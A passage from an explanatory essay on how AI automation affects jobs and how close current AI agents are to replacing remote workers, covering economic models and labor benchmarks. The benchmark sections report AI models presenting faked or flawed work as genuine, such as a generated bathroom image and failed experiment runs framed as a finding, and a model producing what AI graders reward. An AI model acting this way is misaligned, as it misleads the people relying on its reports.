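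Companies need time to learn whether they can trust an AI system to work unsupervised. Suppose a company will let one sign contracts once it is confident that fewer than one in 10,000 contains a disastrous mistake. To be 95 percent sure, it would need to see about 30,000 contracts in a row without such a mistake. A company that signs 500 contracts a year would need sixty years, and a person would have to read every contract until then. Firms could shorten this by pooling their records, and a large software vendor might collect 30,000 contracts in a week. But the record applies only to the system that produced it. If the vendor replaces the model every few months, customers may have to start over or accept the new version with less evidence.

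These obstacles would matter most in the next few years. For example, managers who still read every contract keep σ low for now, and nobody will know whether that reading is essential until some company stops doing it.

### What would show which side is right?

GDP data are unlikely to show soon how easily the economy can work around tasks AI cannot do, because GDP follows similar paths for decades across Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Measurements within industries could provide an answer earlier.

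Price cuts offer one of the cleaner tests of substitution. When an AI company lowers the price of an unchanged model, any shift in how its customers divide work between the model and their staff comes from the price, not from better technology. The shift would still combine changes in the proportions of AI and human work with tasks that pass from staff to the model, but a researcher with a firm's task records could separate the two.

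Tracking spending on a fixed list of tasks, such as translation and bookkeeping, would also help estimate σ. If the price of these tasks falls by 90 percent relative to everything else, relative spending on them should fall by about 80 percent at a σ of 0.3 and by 68 percent at 0.5. It would stay the same at a σ of 1 and rise tenfold at a σ of 2. The list has to be fixed in advance because total spending on AI will rise as AI takes on new tasks, even if σ is low. The same problem makes the income share of computers hard to interpret.

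An even simpler check is to look at a company that keeps its staff while AI takes over much of its work. Suppose the automated tasks made up 60 percent of its costs. If the remaining work stays the same, output can reach at most 1.5 times its earlier level if σ is 0.3, or 2.5 times if σ is 0.5. A company that tripled its output would be evidence against both values, as long as output was measured in products that customers paid for, not lines of code or pages of text. Firms founded since AI became capable are the ones to compare with older competitors, because they can leave out tasks that established firms are organized around.

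Researchers can measure the effect of a legal bottleneck by comparing places with different laws. If one state let software renew prescriptions without a doctor and its neighbor did not, the difference in patients treated per doctor would show how much requiring a doctor lowers productivity. If the numbers barely differed, the bottleneck would be something else, perhaps patients who still want to see a doctor.

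Researchers could also track whether σ changes as machines take on more work. The reply to Barnett suggests that σ could fall as cheap work becomes abundant and scarce work starts to limit output, while successful redesign should raise it. The evidence so far is mixed. Oberfield and Raval found that the elasticity between capital and labor in US manufacturing declined slightly between 1972 and 2007. In Jerbashian's European data, it stayed below 1 but increased over time as firms accumulated more computers and software.

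## Why do jobs survive when most of their tasks are automated?

Estimates of σ describe whole industries and economies, but whether one accountant keeps a job depends on how the tasks inside that job fit together, and on how much more accounting customers buy when it gets cheaper. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The Toronto economist Joshua Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this is only one possibility. Lawyers who hand over 90 percent of their work might have less to do, and firms would then need fewer of them.

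### A job with five tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model, in which the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together, to a single worker. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of a task rises in proportion to the hours spent on it. A machine does a task at a fixed quality for a fixed rent and takes none of the worker's time. When a machine takes over a task, the worker therefore has more hours for the others, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

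Suppose a consultant has five days and five tasks: research, data analysis, slides, scheduling and advising the client. The consultant spends a day on each. Call the resulting quality 1, so that output is also 1. Now let machines that work at quality 1 take over one task after another:

| Tasks automated | Days for each remaining task | Output | Quality the next machine needs to raise output |
|---|---|---|---|
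| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.44 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 4.63 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Output rises sixfold, even though the machines are no better than the consultant was, because the consultant now does the remaining two tasks two and a half times as well. The first machine is worth having even if its work is less than half as good as the consultant's. The fourth has to be better than the consultant originally was, because it replaces someone who now spends two and a half days on the task. The fifth has to be five times as good as the consultant originally was to raise output.

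The example overstates the gain from extra time, because few people write a report five times as well in five days as in one. If quality doubles only when the time quadruples, output still peaks when two tasks remain, but at 2.5 instead of 6.25.

### What happens to pay before the last task goes?

Gans and Goldfarb find that labor income can rise under partial automation, because the machines' work multiplies the value of whatever the person still does. In the five-task job, if machines improve at all five tasks together, the most the firm would pay the consultant is the difference between what it produces with the consultant working full time on the last task and what it produces with machines alone, ignoring machine rents and changes in the product's price.

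| Machine quality at every task | Output with the consultant | Output without | Most the firm would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 405 | 243 | 162 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 4.5 | 2,050 | 1,845 | 205 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 0 |

The size of these numbers means little because it comes from multiplying five qualities together, but the pattern is informative. The consultant's value rises until the machine is four-fifths as good at the last task, then falls to zero as the machine closes the remaining gap. When pay peaks, the consultant accounts for only 20 percent of output, down from 60 percent when machine quality was 2, so a falling share of output can be an earlier warning than a falling wage.

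Consultants might not receive the full amount, since a firm with a machine that is nearly good enough can bargain harder. Gans says the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible. Pay and employment also depend on which tasks are automated, and Gans cites work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on expertise. If software automates an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, fewer people qualify for it, and pay can rise while employment falls. If software automates the expert part instead, more people can do the remaining work, and pay can fall while employment rises.

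### Do people really work better when a machine takes part of the job?

The best field test involves payment machines at supermarket checkouts rather than AI. Gong and Png (2023), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, studied four stores in Singapore with two kinds of counter. At conventional counters, cashiers scanned, packed and took payment. At the others, cashiers only scanned and packed, and customers paid at a machine. Store managers rotated 38 cashiers among the counters daily for 38 days, so Gong and Png could compare each cashier's work at both kinds of counter, using about 152,000 transactions.

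Cashiers scanned 10.9 percent faster when they did not have to take payment, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 17 percent. Slower cashiers improved the most. Gong and Png calculate that a counter could serve 2.11 customers a minute instead of 1.52. Of that gain, 0.36 came from no longer handling payment and 0.23 from faster scanning, so counting only the automated task would have missed over a third of the benefit. Measured customers per counter-hour rose less, by around 21 percent, presumably because cashiers sometimes have to wait for customers.

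The result depends on comparing cashiers with themselves. Without controls for differences between stores or cashiers, the gain is 6 percent and could be zero. Customers also chose their own counter, though Gong and Png found no strong sign that this explains the difference. A bigger limitation is that the cashiers did the remaining task faster, apparently because they were less tired. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker instead spends longer on each remaining task and does it better. The experiment supports the broader idea that removing one task can improve the others, but not the assumption that task qualities multiply, which has yet to be tested directly.

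Automation may benefit workers in ways that don't show up in their pay. *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers* studies a chain that made the same change. Cashiers there valued the scan-only job at 1.5 to 7.3 percent of their wages, and their heart rates were 3.5 percent lower. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans shows that two jobs with identical payrolls can differ in hours worked and mix of tasks, so wage records can miss much of what automation does to a job.

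### Why exposure scores can mislead

Much of the public discussion of AI and jobs relies on exposure scores. The best-known study, *GPTs are GPTs* by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. It estimates that around 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas complains that readers tend to take "80 percent exposed" to mean that 80 percent of the job will disappear.

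When machines take over the consultant's first three tasks, the consultant is 60 percent exposed. In the model, the firm still wants all of the consultant's hours, although adding up the tasks one by one suggests that it needs 60 percent fewer. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements.

Exposure scores can also understate the risk of job loss. More of a management consultant's tasks are exposed to AI than a truck driver's, but Imas thinks truck drivers are at greater risk because long-haul driving consists mostly of one task. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If nineteen other tasks remain, the firm still needs the worker after spending the money. If it is the only task left, the firm also saves the worker's wage. Imas doesn't test this prediction, but it follows from an ordinary investment calculation and doesn't depend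 on the O-ring model.

Automation may also come in jumps. Suppose each machine in the five-task example rents for 1.5 units of output. With one machine of quality 1, the firm has 0.94 left after rent, less than the 1 it had before, so a firm that tries a single tool would conclude that AI isn't profitable. With two machines it has 1.63 left, and with three, 1.75. If machines improve smoothly, the firm uses none until their quality reaches about 0.93, then rents two at once, and adds a third at about 0.99.

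A commenter on Imas's essay warned white-collar workers that "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." The commenter expected firms to see little reason to automate the final tasks until nearly all the others were automated, and then to do it overnight.

### Chains of tasks and the cost of checking

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, machines do acceptable work without supervision. Current AI systems often don't, so somebody has to check their work, and how much checking is needed depends on the order of the tasks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps done in a fixed order. Take a data scientist who finds data, analyzes it and drafts a report. AI could do all three steps, with the data scientist checking its work either after each step or only once, when the report is drafted. Demirer and colleagues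 call the second arrangement an AI chain.

For a single step, AI saves time only if

time to check ÷ AI's success rate < time to do the step by hand

The checking time is divided by the AI's success rate because the worker has to prompt the AI and check again after each failure. If a step takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to check, using an AI that succeeds 70 percent of the time takes an expected 8.6 minutes, so the worker should do the step by hand. The AI would need a success rate above 75 percent to save time. If a step takes as long to check as to do, even a perfectly reliable AI can't save time on it as long as somebody checks that step separately. A lawyer who has to read every cited case before signing an AI's brief may be close to this position.

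Chains change the calculation because the worker pays for only one check per attempt. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples (calling their units minutes), the steps are:

| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to check | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

A worker who considers each step separately would do the first two by hand and give the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps, it gets them all right only about 26 percent of the time, so the worker checks the final output about four times on average. That takes 15.6 minutes. AI therefore does the second step even though it usually fails at it, because stopping for a person in the middle would take longer.

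This relies on the strong assumption that a four-minute look at the final output reveals an error in any of the three steps. A well-written report can rest on the wrong data. In this example, the chain loses its advantage over the 35.4-minute arrangement once each check takes more than about nine minutes, which could easily happen if the worker also had to check the first step's output. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains might take longer to check, but argue that chaining still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than each added step would on its own.

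The order of steps also affects whether AI is used. In another example, a workflow has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't, so its exposure score is the same in either order. If the two kinds alternate, the worker does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both in a chain and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

When tasks form a chain, the time saved can also jump as AI improves. In a two-step example, AI saves no time until its general quality reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. From there to about 0.92, it does only the easier step, and the total time falls from 14 minutes to 10.3. Beyond 0.92 it does both steps, and the time falls to 4 minutes by the end of the scale, so most of the saving comes from the last 0.08 of improvement.

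### Do firms use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in O*NET, the occupation database that Barnett also used. They combined it with Eloundou's exposure ratings and Anthropic's data on which tasks people use Claude for. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they asked a language model to order each occupation's tasks. They repeated some of the tests on 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had written down in sequence.

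AI-executed tasks cluster in O*NET, where the average run was 1.45 tasks long, more than random shuffling produced. Most AI use still involves one task at a time. A task was also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the task next to it was, after controlling for the type of occupation or activity. Whether AI did a task two places away made no difference.

The evidence on scattered tasks is weaker. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, a November 2025 draft, reported substantially lower AI use in occupations whose AI-suitable tasks were scattered. In the October 2026 version, that relationship is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero in O*NET, though it does appear in the documented business processes. Demirer and colleagues suggest that task order is measured better in the business processes. That is plausible, but only 4 percent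 of the steps in those processes have an AI-use label, and the labels come from an approximate match to O*NET tasks.

These results are all correlations. Adjacent tasks may both be done by AI because they are alike in some way that the controls miss, and chatbot conversations do not show whether a firm has reorganized its work. In a randomized test, AI would do a run of adjacent steps in some offices and scattered steps in others, and researchers would compare how long the staff took.

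Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how AT&T replaced telephone operators with automatic switching. For a long time, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the technology improved or service areas grew. They argue that one task can hold up automation when many other tasks depend on it.

### Who does what is left?

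Firms can also divide the remaining work differently. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a firm pays a wage that reflects every skill a job requires, even for hours spent on simpler tasks, so a professor earns a professor's rate while wiping the board. Giving that chore to a cleaner would save money if the hand-off took no effort, but someone would have to find a cleaner mid-lecture and explain what to do. Jobs include tasks that a lower-paid worker could do because handing them over takes effort.

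AI favors both broader and narrower jobs, in different ways. It reduces the skill and time that tasks require, which makes broad jobs cheaper. It can also write the summary that one worker passes to the next, which makes narrow jobs cheaper. Demirer and colleagues don't predict which effect will be larger, and say that firms have not had AI long enough for the data to show it. Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose AI starts reading images. The hospital might have the radiologist both talk with other doctors and monitor the AI, or it might hire a specialist to do the monitoring. Either way, radiologist would remain an occupation in the statistics, but the work would change.

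### More workers or fewer?

Even so, a firm may not keep as many people as before. If a consultant produces six times as much and clients want no more consulting, one consultant replaces six. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten, the price falls to a tenth, and customers buy the same number of calculators, the firm needs only one worker. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, sales roughly triple and the firm needs about three. At an elasticity of 1 it keeps all ten, and at 1.5 it needs about 32.

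The elasticity of demand can change over an industry's life. Bessen found that jobs in the US cotton textile and steel industries grew quickly alongside automation for a century or more. Demand was highly elastic at first because few people had as much cloth as they wanted. Once most people did, further automation cut jobs.

Bank tellers are the most frequently cited case. In 1969 a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island installed a cash-dispensing machine, and hundreds of thousands of ATMs followed. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, uses tellers to argue that technology moves workers to new tasks more often than it replaces them. According to figures from Bessen quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, ATMs reduced the number of tellers an average urban branch needed from about 21 to about 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more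 of them. Banks needed 62 percent more branches to keep the same number of tellers, and teller employment grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine*.

In those decades, states and Congress also relaxed the rules on where banks could open branches, so ATMs caused only part of the growth. The growth did not last. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, more than 40 percent below the 2010 figure if the two counts are comparable, and projects a further 13 percent decline by 2035. It attributes the decline to banks closing branches as customers bank online and deposit checks by phone. Oks's widely shared 2026 essay also blames the iPhone rather than the ATM.

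The ATM did part of the teller's work, but the branch still needed people for the rest. Once customers could bank on their phones, they had no reason to visit the branch. Neither the O-ring model nor Jones and Tonetti's accounts for tasks that disappear this way.

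## How close are current systems to a drop-in remote worker?

Software took over much of a bank teller's work decades before the job began to disappear, so a list of the tasks AI can do is a weak guide to whether it can replace someone. It is more informative to give an AI system a whole project that a person was once paid to do and check whether a client would accept the result. By November 2026, the best system could produce acceptable work for about two in five freelance projects, but no system could yet meet the standard that one research institute sets for its own staff.

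### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to measuring this. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork. The work includes 3D models, architectural drawings, logos, animation, audio editing, data analysis and web apps. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. The averages work out to about $22 an hour, so the index covers fairly cheap professional work rather than the kind a law firm or an engineering consultancy sells.

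For each project, an AI agent (a system that uses software to work through a job in many steps) gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three human judges compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The RLI score is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

Scale Labs reports 94.4 percent agreement between judges. This is less impressive because almost every project failed when the test began. Two judges who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time. A new measurement would be more informative now that many projects pass.

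When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 percent. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety, in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November leaderboard with 41.3 percent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8 percent.

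The Center for AI Safety says the top score is doubling every three months. That is right for the year as a whole, but the progress came in jumps. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9 percent, only slightly above the July record, and then Fable 5.2 more than doubled that score. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, a score can't keep doubling once it is past 50 percent. The ratio of successes to failures has no such limit, and it rose 27-fold, from about 1 success per 39 failures to 7 per 10. If that ratio kept growing at the same pace, the score would reach 90 percent around September 2027 and 99 percent in mid-2028. However, one model accounts for most of the recent gain, and the projects that still fail may be harder in ways the past year's trend doesn't capture.

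The agents' setup also improved. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, because agents tended to overrate their own work. Some of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent must therefore come from the setup rather than better models, and nobody has published how much. This matters little for the question of replacing workers, since a firm would also use the best setup it could get.

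If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950 in computing, compared with an average freelancer price of $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would work out to about $360 per acceptable deliverable. Actual spending was lower because the Center for AI Safety chose budgets that most projects would not exhaust. Neither estimate includes paying someone to check which deliverables are acceptable.

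### What the index leaves out

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so a score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI can do 41.3 percent of remote work. It excludes physical work, jobs that run for months, anything that needs direct contact with the client, such as tutoring or customer service, and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results.

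Scale Labs also started with 550 projects and kept only those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. That makes the test fair, but it probably removed much of what makes freelancing difficult, such as clients who forget to send a measurement or want something different from what the brief describes. The agent is given a clear request and every file it needs.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) made the same criticism of this index and two similar tests. They expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI can automate a digital profession from end to end.

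### Why AI judges were too generous

Agents most often complete projects that involve making sound effects, logos or advertisements, separating a voice from music, writing reports, or looking up data. The hardest projects involve many files that must match each other, such as a house that has to look consistent from every side. Welingelichte Kringen reports that programming projects also often go wrong.

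Some failures are hard to see. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture, but it had used an image generator instead of producing the picture from its 3D model, which was a crude, untextured shape. In another project, Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but a judge found that the prongs holding the stone were rounded off in a way no jeweler would accept.

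Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the agent's threshold until it passed about as many projects from four earlier models as people did. It then tried the agent on two newer models:

| Models | Share that human judges passed | Share that the AI judge passed |
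|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated how good the new ones were. According to the Center, this happened because judging a project takes the same skills as doing one. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the geometry, so an agent that struggles with such programs will miss the fake bathroom.

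The way the judge was adjusted probably contributed. Matching the overall pass rate fixes how many projects the judge accepts, but not which ones. A judge that accepted the wrong 3 percent would look just as well calibrated, but would accept far too many projects once newer models could make poor work look polished. The same problem could affect other cheaper tests, and any firm that hopes to use one AI to check another's work.

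### Longer projects were not harder

On the RLI, agents completed projects that had taken freelancers longer at least as often as shorter ones, and if anything slightly more often. Many forecasts assume instead that work which takes people longer is harder for AI. The agents could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a video game, but they finished other work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art or coding.

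The index mixes very different kinds of work, and the kind seems to matter more than the length. Length could still matter within one kind, such as animation, but the July data can't show whether it does, because Fable 5's 15.8 percent is only about 38 projects, and dividing those by length leaves few in each group. Still, the result suggests that AI won't simply take over short remote jobs before long ones.

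### Can AI do the work of an AI research institute?

Epoch AI, the institute that published Barnett's estimate of remote work, has tested AI on its own staff's tasks. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the first attempt, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular work. The agents failed every task, but Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Epoch then built a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the background a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no help from people. This is closer to hiring someone than the RLI is, because the model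 has to find out how the organization likes things done.

Epoch scored AI models' work against the checklist it would apply to an employee's, where a score of 100 percent means Epoch could hand the task over. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and again none met the employee standard.

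Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65 percent as two-thirds of the way to automation, partly because the models may be meeting the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Its report might have met many items on a checklist, including clear writing and correct calculations, and still have misled readers.

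Every task would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. Suppose a report meets 13 of its 20 requirements. An editor who doesn't know which seven it fails has to check all 20, and some of the fixes will mean redoing other parts. Small error rates also compound, as in Kremer's model. An AI that met each requirement 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would meet all 20 only 36 percent of the time.

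The average leaves out some progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as AI masters them, the score will cover only the remaining work, and it could stay at 65 percent while AI takes over more of the institute's work. Eleven tasks at one small organization are also a narrow sample. Still, the people who set the standard do this work every day, and they gave the models what a new hire would need.

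The 41.3 percent result on the RLI is compatible with the failures at Epoch. Making a passable logo from a clear brief is easier than designing an experiment that answers the right question, so Fable 5.2 may be able to do the first reliably without being much use as a researcher.

### Tests that a program can grade

Agents' Last Exam avoids the expense of human judges by using only work that a program can grade. The computer scientist Dawn Song, whom *AI #172* quotes, says that each task comes from a real project that an expert had already completed, and that more than 300 experts helped to build the test. It covers 55 non-physical occupations. The version on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard has 122 public tasks, and the scores include these:

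| Model | Tasks passed | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Gemini 4 Carbon earns more than three-quarters of the available credit but completes fewer than half of the tasks. Epoch found the same gap between credit earned and tasks completed.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each pass these tasks at about twice the rate they pass RLI projects. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Epoch's finding that leading models do best when the goal is well defined, as it must be for a program to grade the task.

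OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. On Agents' Last Exam it earned 5.2 points more partial credit than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 more than Fable 5.2, according to the OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If OpenAI's baseline is the same as Snorkel's, the new model scored about 78 percent. OpenAI also put the cost per task at about 5 percent of Fable 5.2's, but it ran Fable at its most expensive setting, and nine of the 122 tasks did not count toward Fable's score.

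GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US output, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22 percent less. The gain shows steady progress between two models released a short time apart, but outsiders can't tell from it how close either model is to a professional. OpenAI also built an automated grader for the original GDPval. According to the Center for AI Safety, the grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

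Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think GDPval and Agents' Last Exam make a mistake by choosing fields according to their share of GDP or a government list of occupations. Because AI's effects are very uneven, they would rather measure the fields where the best models matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. That is sensible for tracking the frontier, but the dull fields matter more for judging whether AI could replace nearly all workers, since a weak link could be in any of them. Kan and colleagues also observe that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. A cheaper model's score is the relevant one for those tasks.

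### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time, usually 50 or 80 percent. At 80 percent, that length rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Some forecasters have extended the trend to newer models. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organization 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best ones could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own.

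In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that these figures greatly overstate what AI does in practice. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published in the fall of 2026 on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, AI handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were roughly six hours (41 times Google's figure) and nine hours (33 times OpenAI's).

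Much of the gap may come from how each side measures time. METR's figures are based on how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer who is new to it. METR has acknowledged that someone who works on the same code every day might finish up to ten times faster. So a nine-hour task on METR's scale might take an OpenAI engineer about an hour. That still leaves a three- or fourfold gap, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. Benchmarks favor tasks with a clear right answer because a program has to grade them.

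The 9- and 16-minute figures also call for caution because, if success depends only weakly on task length, a small change in the success rate moves the 80 percent point a long way. If success fell by 2 percentage points each time task length doubled, a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings, would amount to a difference of only about 10 points in the success rate. The RLI results suggest that a weak dependence is possible, since success there did not fall with length at all. In that case, neither the benchmark's hours nor Naam's minutes would be a good guide to what working with the system is like, and its success rate on the tasks one actually has would be more useful.

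Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. At OpenAI, the length of task at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or the *AI 2027* forecast implied. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and task lengths doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months, which would delay the forecasts but do little to undermine them. A widening gap would be a reason to doubt the forecasts. But the data cover only four months at one company, and OpenAI changed its method during the year. Staff may also have given AI harder work as it improved, which would hold down the measured success rate. Naam thinks METR understands the problem and credits it with working on better benchmarks.

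Both companies' data come from people who build AI, so they cover an occupation where the tools are best and the users most experienced. An accounting firm might see lower success rates, or higher ones if its tasks are more routine.

### What would a colleague do that these systems can't?

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about working with AI, gave Fable 5.2 a much more open-ended task than any benchmark: launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sales representatives which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, then wrote a marketing plan and set prices. Only sales will show whether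 anyone wants the newsletter, but few new employees could have done as much from two sentences of instruction.

Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, using AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He points out that this definition leaves out dealing with people and the physical world, and so most actual jobs, in which the computer is one part of the work.

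The newsletter also depended on information that governments publish. Much of what an employee needs to know is not written down, such as why the firm dropped a supplier or which client wants a phone call before an invoice. The RLI avoids this problem by putting all the needed information in the brief. Epoch's test included some unwritten knowledge, and the models had trouble picking up patterns from examples. Given many samples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 still produced a crowded graph, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

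Intelligence and judgment also seem to improve at different rates. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems yet often misunderstands what the user wanted. It is also good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. Thezvi therefore finds it most useful when someone has set up the work so that it doesn't need wisdom. The post is one writer's impression plus a collection of mostly negative reactions from others, but the failure it describes is the same as in the pilot experiment at Epoch, where the model did skilled work in support of the wrong conclusion. A manager who has to remove the need for judgment from every task is still doing an important part of the job.

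People also get better at a job by doing it. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models can do the same, and the first results suggested that they struggle. AI has improved very quickly at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game played by clicking through a long series of decisions. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest level of the game's 2026 sequel, GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs, compared with about 95 percent for top human players.

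Those gains came mostly from new models, not from one model learning as it played. A firm that employs AI would also benefit from new releases, but they would bring no added knowledge of its clients. Employers might partly make up for this by keeping detailed notes for the model to read, but nobody has yet shown that notes can replace a year of experience.

Reliability is the last difference, and it depends on how many steps a job has. The analyst firm Signal65 found that the best model it had measured completed 98.6 percent of single office jobs correctly, but about 90 percent of five-step workflows for IT staff, where the model also has to look things up between steps. Even without the extra lookups, a model that succeeds 98.6 percent of the time on each step would have a 49 percent chance of completing 50 linked steps without an error. Models are also inconsistent from one attempt to the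 next. OpenAI reports that on a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

A firm that runs 10,000 jobs a month with a 98.6 percent success rate has about 140 failures. If the model flagged them, a person could redo only those 140. But GPT-5.5 handed over its fake bathroom as finished work and GPT-6 Astra presented its faulty experiment as a discovery, so somebody may have to check all 10,000. Good employees make mistakes too, but they often say which parts of their work they are unsure about. An AI that did this consistently could take on many more jobs even if its scores didn't rise.

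### Robots

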